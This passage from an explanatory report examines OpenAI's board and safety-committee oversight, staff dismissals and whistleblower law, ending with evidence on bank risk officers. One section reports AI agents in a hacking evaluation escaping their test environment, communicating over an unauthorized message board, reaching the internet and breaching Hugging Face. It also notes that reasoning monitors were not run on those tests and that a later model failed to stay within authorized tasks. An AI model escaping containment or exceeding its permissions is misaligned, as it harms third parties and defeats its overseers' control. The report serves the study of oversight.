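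Two senior colleagues also had doubts about Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman disputed the attacks on his character, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

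Toner has an interest in defending her vote, but her account of ChatGPT is specific and concerns what the board complained about. If directors learned of the product from Twitter, as she says, they had no chance to delay its launch. Sutskever's testimony suggests that the board was also slow to act. He worked inside the company and still took about a year to act on his doubts, so an executive would have had little reason to fear the board during that year.

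Pressure from people with no vote on the board reversed Altman's removal. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman returned with Microsoft's support. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Musk's lawsuit alleged that Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft had worked together to force out the board's majority. OpenAI said it "categorically disagrees" with the suit.

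No one seriously doubted the directors' legal authority to dismiss Altman, but going through with it would have hurt the board more than it hurt him. If most of the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with no one to run its models, and Microsoft would have employed those people under Altman, beyond the nonprofit's reach.

The directors may instead have failed because they handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important partners. They might have kept the staff's support if they had gathered their evidence and explained it to them. But the directors complained that they had been told too little, which would have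 left them with less evidence to present. With better information, they might also have been able to use a milder power earlier, such as delaying a launch.

### The Deployment Safety Board disputes

Some of the testimony concerned OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which sits below the company's board of directors and reviews models before they reach the public. Critics say this review failed twice, once with a test of GPT-4 in India and once with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo.

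Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to AIChief's summary. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

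OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. This was a fair reply to Musk's claim to be the defender of safety, but it didn't address whether the review came too late. Even when a model is fairly harmless, staff learn from a skipped review whether the process is compulsory. The episode also shows that OpenAI's partner could release a model to the public before OpenAI's reviewers had finished with it.

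Journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman told Murati the company's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety review. When Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, he denied having said so. If that account is right, an executive tried to remove a check by misreporting legal advice, and it came to light only because Murati asked. Directors would have had no obvious way to notice, because when everyone believes a review is unnecessary, there is no missed deadline or bad result to report. Altman's general defense of his honesty at the trial does not answer this allegation in detail, and an innocent misunderstanding could also explain the conflicting accounts.

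The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury ruled on Musk's legal claims, not on whether each witness described these reviews accurately.

### The committee's two formal delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, gave the best evidence that a board committee has restrained an AI developer. In May 2026 he told the court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model, and that it had met no pushback. In an interview shortly after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, he had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, according to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

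Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript. The report welcomes the delays but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for them. The company also has not published the contract that is supposed to give the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

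Those details would change how strong the two delays are as evidence. If the committee asked for three more days to finish testing a minor update and the product team had time to spare, the team would agree whether or not it feared the committee. Agreement would mean much more if the committee had held up a flagship model for two months while a rival was about to launch. Kolter's testimony fits both cases. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

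His less formal delays may matter more in everyday work. A product team that knows the committee will ask for missing test results has a reason to produce them before the meeting. The committee then influences what the safety unit tests without issuing an order or risking a confrontation like the one in 2023.

Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose, since staff may speak more freely in private and a description of an unfixed danger could help attackers. It also does little to weaken the committee's authority over executives, who know what happened. But it leaves employees, governments and the public unable to tell whether the committee is strict or simply goes along with executives.

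### Decisions before and after the Hugging Face breach

The committee is only known to have delayed releases, but OpenAI's most serious known failure of control, in July 2026, happened during internal testing. The company was measuring how well several models could hack, including a research model it did not plan to release. Agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

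Staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI as saying that stopping it "was not required".

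On July 4 the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7, according to CyberScoop. By July 8 the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13.

OpenAI didn't realize its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 19 another internal alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations. They connected their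 agents to the breach on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. OpenAI distinguishes the team that saw this from the leaders of the July 5 response, and says neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to those leaders. Both accounts can be true. If they are, the people who had the information were not the people deciding whether to continue, and a board relying on those leaders would have been at least one step further from the facts.

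The decision on June 27 is easier to excuse than the restart. On-call responders see many alerts, most of them harmless, and stopping an expensive evaluation for each one would make testing impossible. By July 7, staff knew that agents had disabled an internal service. They restarted the tests three days after the outage, with fixes for the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI says the broader implications were not yet understood. That was a reason to find out more before restarting, although hindsight makes the connection look more obvious than it was. The company now concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

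An earlier choice about monitoring made these judgments harder. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A director could have found this gap without technical insight by asking which tests the software did not cover.

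It is unknown whether any director asked. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later. Both statements describe the committee's role after the breach. Not For Private Gain says the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether it played any part in the decisions that followed. OpenAI's August 26 summary of its findings credits outside advisers by name but doesn't mention the committee.

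Outside investigators have not filled this gap. OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine events between July 7 and July 13, after the May observation, the June alert and the first repairs. Their report focuses mainly on how the agents worked together. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the incident, but OpenAI wrote the public account of its own staff's decisions.

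OpenAI has since changed its rules for such decisions and is writing clearer instructions on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Making a pause the default should help when staff are unsure, provided that the system classes the alert as severe.

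### The release of GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A few weeks later, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

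OpenAI then widened the pauses. For two weeks, it suspended one kind of training for models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18. It started the large run on August 28. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first public warning, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

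OpenAI announced each of these steps as a company decision. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the Critical rating to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but that doesn't show she made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are sufficient. Executives then decide on the launch, and the SSC can stop them. The launch went ahead, so the committee must have chosen not to block it. It may have approved the plan as it stood, or demanded some of the stronger protections first. Kolter's two formal delays can't include Astra, since he testified about them in May.

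Not For Private Gain argues that the decision lacked a proper standard. The April 2025 framework did not set out safeguards for a model at the Critical level because OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. When the company gave Astra that rating, it had announced an update but had not made one, so the critics call the protections improvised. OpenAI could reply that it knew more about the danger in August 2026 than in 2025, and that safeguards designed for the actual model may be better than ones written in advance. But a committee without a written standard has to rely heavily on management's opinion that the safeguards are good enough.

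In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorized tasks. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* also attributes the cancellation to the company. It isn't clear whether executives decided on their own or the SSC asked for it.

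The shelving shows that OpenAI will give up a planned product when its safety tests go badly, which is evidence that the safety unit's findings can matter. It is weaker evidence of control by the board, because executives had their own reasons for caution after the summer's breach, which several state attorneys general were asking about. Stronger evidence would be a case where executives wanted to launch and the directors stopped them, but none of the publicly described decisions about Astra clearly fits that description.

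### Part-time directors and borrowed staff

Critics mainly complain that the SSC can't do its job with the people it has. All its members are part-time directors with other work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

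Taylor's division of labor is defensible up to a point, because duplicating the company's safety research inside the nonprofit would be wasteful. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). They include teams for safeguards, dangerous capabilities, training methods and investigations. The SSC can question them and get their help, but they answer to the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. A researcher who tells the committee that her department's tests were rushed is criticizing managers who control her budget and promotion.

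Even a small staff of its own would let the committee follow up on its questions between meetings. For example, an analyst could read the security unit's incident reports each week and ask why a test had continued after an alert. That might have brought the June 27 decision to the directors' attention before the July 7 restart. It would not have worked if the analyst saw only the reports managers chose to forward, so the committee would also need a rule requiring employees to report certain incidents to it directly. In 2025 comments published by SecurityWeek, Nathan Calvin of Encode, who later co-wrote *Not For Private Gain*, called himself "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

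David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, argued in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture more than a lack of rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, giving directors more reports will help less than giving the people who write them enough time to find problems.

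Critics also point to turnover. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published a year after the restructuring, counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research from two of the four. Moving researchers does not necessarily reduce the total effort, but it can keep a committee from learning about problems, because the person who used to warn it may have left or have a new manager.

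Some directors have business ties that could affect their judgment. Not For Private Gain reports that six of the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. One is Adam D'Angelo, an SSC member in 2024, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. This doesn't prove he has ever voted in his own interest, and people who understand AI often have money or careers in the industry. Not For Private Gain also acknowledges that Altman is the only manager on the board, so most directors are independent under a narrow definition.

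OpenAI strengthened the committee in at least one respect by adding the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. In November it also began giving four outside research groups access to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this evaluation independent. If these groups can report directly to the committee, they could give it findings that managers had not selected.

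OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions. The 2025 agreement requires a report at least every year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and the company appears not to have published one by mid-November. The critics want the company to disclose how often the SSC has delayed a model, what staff and money the committee has, and when it learned of the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic has already published a comparable document, its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which closes with commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's agreement requires the company, not the SSC, to report, so the committee could still say nothing publicly.

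## Who supervises the security unit when it investigates the company's own safety staff?

AI developers have good reasons to investigate their own employees, who may be able to reach a model's weights or designs without breaking in. According to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen models including GPT-4. Reuters reported in November 2026 that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security for years.

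An OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is charged with planting a recording device, allegedly in a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Better network defenses don't protect against a hidden microphone. To find one, a security unit has to examine its colleagues' movements, messages and contacts, and an executive could use the same powers against a critic.

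### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's examination of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

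The dismissals came out of a leak investigation. On September 1, the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. This was sensitive because safety staff look for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article "confused". Within weeks, the company opened an inquiry into who had talked to the site.

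Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI's security investigators called in the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

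OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, which The Indian Express (2026) published in full, also cites a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described, and says the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved.

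The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They describe what OpenAI told them as follows.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | The rules in force during the investigation, and his remaining messages |
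| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He had permission and removed company secrets first | The permission, and the document he sent |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had old access from recruiting work, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | Email logs, and her requests to have the access removed |

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, which leaves open whether the company objected to how Wang used it. Wang's account of one mistaken click conflicts with the charge of repeated access.

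Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests (Associated Press, 2026). Korbak had argued internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

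The fact that the researchers worked on safety is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Safety staff talk to outside experts far more than most employees do, so investigators honestly looking for a leak about model designs would probably look at them early. The same contacts make it easy to dismiss them on a pretext, since almost any long collaboration will include a message that someone can call unauthorized.

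### The letter to the Safety and Security Committee

On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They urged the company to keep its promise to give outside assessors standing access, preserve its ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion with outside researchers, and write clear rules for such contacts. They did not ask for their jobs back, or for the committee to review how the company had dismissed them.

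The letter went to the directors who oversee OpenAI's research leaders, but the public reply came from those leaders, in a note the next day. They said they agreed about monitoring and remained committed to outside assessment. Coverage through the end of October mentions no review of the dismissals by the SSC or the board. The committee discloses little, so a private review is possible.

Outsiders can't check the facts that matter most. They haven't seen OpenAI's policies from the summer, when, according to the letter, the company was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. They don't know whether the documents Balesni shared were as clean as he says, or what the further breach of trust was. The letter mentions a rumor about a shared "board-level memo", but the three say OpenAI never put that allegation to them. If the deleted Signal messages can't be recovered, even the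 company may have to infer what they contained. Deleting messages is consistent with hiding a leak, but Korbak says it is also a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, TheZvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He also accepts that a company with good grounds for a firing may be legally and ethically unable to publish them. Both points are fair, but neither establishes what happened. Directors can demand the investigators' file, so they could find out far more than the public can.

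### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, following an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves.

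Aschenbrenner gave his own version in an interview summarized in TheZvi's *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

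The main official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a different document, a brainstorming memo he considered harmless, with outside researchers six months earlier. But according to *OpenAI #8*, he says the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI disputed that connection, telling The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

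OpenAI either punished Aschenbrenner for telling directors about a security weakness they needed to know about, as he claims, or dismissed him for leaking, as it claims, in which case his writing to the board was incidental. Both motives can also operate at once. A manager may have a genuine complaint about a document and treat it more harshly because its author has embarrassed her. A reviewer who checks only whether Aschenbrenner broke a rule would miss this, so the reviewer also has to check how the company treated other people who broke the same rule.

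Both the 2024 and 2026 cases partly concerned documents that safety researchers had shared with outside experts. The researchers say they first made sure the documents contained nothing sensitive. Aschenbrenner says he was told which act led to his dismissal, while the researchers dismissed in 2026 say they were given only general reasons.

### Managers as accuser, investigator and judge

In a typical leak inquiry, executives open the case, the security unit collects the evidence, and the executives decide what it means and what penalty to impose. The unit depends on those same executives for its budget, and even investigators who try to be fair will know which answer their managers expect. An accused employee who is dismissed loses access to company systems the same day, including the emails and permissions that might support her version of events.

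A board learns little about security inquiries into safety staff unless somebody tells it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have no say over inquiries into staff, and directors would normally hear about a dismissal afterwards, in a summary from the executives who ordered it. An employee who wants to warn directors that a security inquiry is really about her safety complaint has to do so while the people she is complaining about can read her work messages and fire her.

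Complaints can also stop with executives before anyone loses a job. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the source of this account, a letter by twenty House Democrats that cites The New York Times. It isn't known whether anyone passed the warning to the SSC. If the directors had heard it, they could have asked about monitoring before the agents escaped.

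Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the dismissals could plausibly have this effect whether or not they were justified. When employees don't know which act led to the dismissals, they tend to avoid anything similar, including contacts the company permits. A board that relies on staff to report problems then hears less, even if management didn't intend that.

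### Checks that a board could impose

The most direct remedy is for directors to supervise the sensitive cases themselves. A board could require the security unit to notify a named director before it investigates anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an outside assessor. That director would approve the scope of the search, including any request to open a personal phone, and would have to read the file before any dismissal took effect. Such cases should be few enough for part-time directors to handle, but the directors would still need help reading the evidence, and the SSC has no known staff of its own.

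Boards already run inquiries when the subject is important enough. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation in November 2026 into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Managers can't investigate their own chief executive, and they have a similar conflict of interest when they investigate an employee who has criticized them, although boards rarely treat it as one.

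Outside lawyers can supply the time and skill that directors lack, provided that the board hires them and decides what they examine. If the chief executive hires them, they have the same client as the security unit. In 2024, OpenAI's board used WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal to rebut two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board said the review had found that worries about the pace of AI development did not cause the dismissal, according to The Hindu's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. Toner and McCauley still defended their decision as part of the board's duty to provide independent oversight. An inquiry into the 2026 dismissals could likewise confirm that someone broke a rule without examining whether the company enforces that rule equally.

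Giving each dismissed employee written reasons would take little effort. The letter could state which rule the company says the employee broke, how and when, without revealing how investigators found the evidence. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a sound reason not to publish such a letter but doesn't explain withholding it from the employee. Company lawyers may worry that the employee will use the letter in court, but that risk is part of its value, because managers who must commit to a reason in advance can't easily replace it with a better one later.

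Clear rules about outside contacts would prevent some of these disputes. When Anthropic announced that METR staff would get employee-like access, it told its employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures. A researcher there knows in advance not to share a note about architecture. Korbak and Balesni say they were working under norms that were still taking shape, which makes it harder to tell a mistake from misconduct.

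Employees also need a way to reach directors without going through management. OpenAI said it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). If the security or legal department receives the calls, a complaint about an improper investigation may go to the people running that investigation. Sending calls to an SSC member or her outside lawyer would avoid this, as long as the security unit were barred from trying to identify callers without that director's consent.

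### What whistleblower law covers

Employees at AI developers used to have weaker protection than they do now. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024), the company later said it had voided such terms for all current and former employees and that its policy protected their right to raise issues with any government agency. Senator Chuck Grassley wanted to see the employment agreements himself, but OpenAI had not handed them over as of August 2024.

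Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve no illegal act. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, partly closes this gap for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the statute, or activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

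Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The reports and the company's responses go to its officers and directors at least every quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. This is the closest thing in law to a protected route to the board. In court, if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

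That shift matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

SB 53 would probably have covered much of Korbak's and Balesni's work, but its list of protected recipients doesn't include outside researchers. These provisions therefore wouldn't protect a message to Greenblatt, even if it described a catastrophic danger. A complaint to a manager about losing the ability to monitor models might qualify for protection if the danger was specific enough. The law also does little for someone in another department who finds the same problem, because it covers only staff with risk duties.

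Grassley's federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. A memo like Aschenbrenner's about espionage would fit the first category. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

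The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, also contains whistleblower protections. It would override state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, so whether California's protections survive alongside the federal ones could depend on its final wording. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

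Individual lawmakers can ask questions in the meantime. The twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 and asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and set a deadline of November 13. As members of what was then the minority party, they could embarrass the company but could not compel an answer.

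### Whether these checks would protect real leakers

A security chief could object that a spy would file a safety complaint before stealing anything, so that the board would have to approve a search of the spy's phone. Each added reviewer also increases the risk that the suspect hears about the inquiry and destroys evidence. These are serious drawbacks at a company whose secrets could be worth billions to a competitor or a foreign state.

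Separating the power to contain a threat from the power to punish can avoid most of the damage. The security unit should be able to suspend an account, preserve the logs and take back a company laptop within minutes, without asking anyone. The director would review the case before any penalty, while the employee stayed at home on full pay. A real thief would gain a few weeks' salary but no further access. Searches of a personal phone are harder to delay because messages can disappear while the investigators wait, so a director would have to be available to decide the same day.

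Whistleblower channels carry less risk than the objection suggests. SB 53 protects reports to managers and public authorities, and a report to a director stays within the company. None of these channels allows an employee to send model designs to a journalist or a rival. A director's review also would not prevent the police from acting on evidence that someone had bugged a meeting room.

The checks would restrain managers most in cases like those of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, where the company had time to act carefully and the dispute was over permission and confidentiality. OpenAI examined the phones a week before it dismissed the three. A director with the investigators' file could have used that week to compare the alleged violations with the rules in force and with the treatment of other staff. If the company's account is accurate, the director's agreement would have given employees a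 better reason to believe it than a statement from the managers who made the decision.

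## What do banks and aircraft makers show about independent risk units?

A board that wants to check a security or safety unit needs information that the unit's managers haven't selected. Some banks have tried to provide it by having the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for limiting the bank's risks, report directly to the board. US aviation regulators went further and authorized employees of aircraft makers to carry out the government's safety checks. Both arrangements are much older than any AI developer's safety committee, and outsiders have studied how well they worked.

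### Chief risk officers at banks

A bank's chief executive usually wants to lend and trade more, and the chief risk officer is supposed to object when the bank takes on too much risk. If she reports to the chief executive, the person she is trying to restrain sets her pay and can keep her warnings from the directors. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, researchers asked whether banks with stronger or more independent risk officers had fared better.

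Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management. An early version of the study covered 74 large companies. The score combines information about the risk officer's standing and the board committee that oversees risk. They mainly measured tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share performance during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year also tended to be followed by lower tail risk in the next.

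The score has no natural unit and combines many factors, so a board can't use it to decide which reform to adopt first. In one alternative version of the score, Ellul and Yerramilli included whether the risk officer reports to the board, but only as one of seven components. A bank with a senior risk officer and an experienced committee could score well even if the officer never reported to the board.

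Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined the reporting line separately. They recorded how 372 US banks were governed in 2006 and followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. They had information on the reporting line for 85 of the larger banks, where an investment of $100 was worth about $74 on average by the end of the period. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they estimated that, compared with the remaining banks, the investment kept about $24 more of its value if the risk officer reported to the board and about $28 less if the officer reported to the chief executive.

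These differences are very large, but they depend on only 13 of the 85 banks. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and the other six had one who reported to the chief executive. With groups this small, one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result.

Other features that sound like good governance did little. Banks whose risk officer sat among the top executives did no better in share price than other banks. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. In the main estimate, a committee had to meet between six and seven times a year for its bank to be expected to do as well as one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Independent directors didn't help either. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted. Reporting to such a board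 gives a risk officer better access to the directors, but they may not want to hear from her.

### Why the reporting line may not be the cause

Neither study can show that changing the reporting line would make a bank safer. A bank whose owners or managers dislike risk might have its risk officer report to the board and also avoid risky mortgages. It would then do better in a crisis even if the risk officer had reported to someone else. Kirschenmann (2011), discussing the paper by Aebi and colleagues at a conference, asked whether its control variables captured how much risk the banks were already taking. If they did not, the estimates were biased.

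Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so a bank's losses could not have caused its reporting line. But they acknowledged they had no valid instrument, meaning something that changed the reporting line without otherwise affecting the bank's results. Ellul and Yerramilli tried an instrument, the average change in the scores of similar banks. This helps only if whatever led those banks to strengthen their risk management did not also make the whole group more careful.

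The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided something closer to an experiment. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. The data covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

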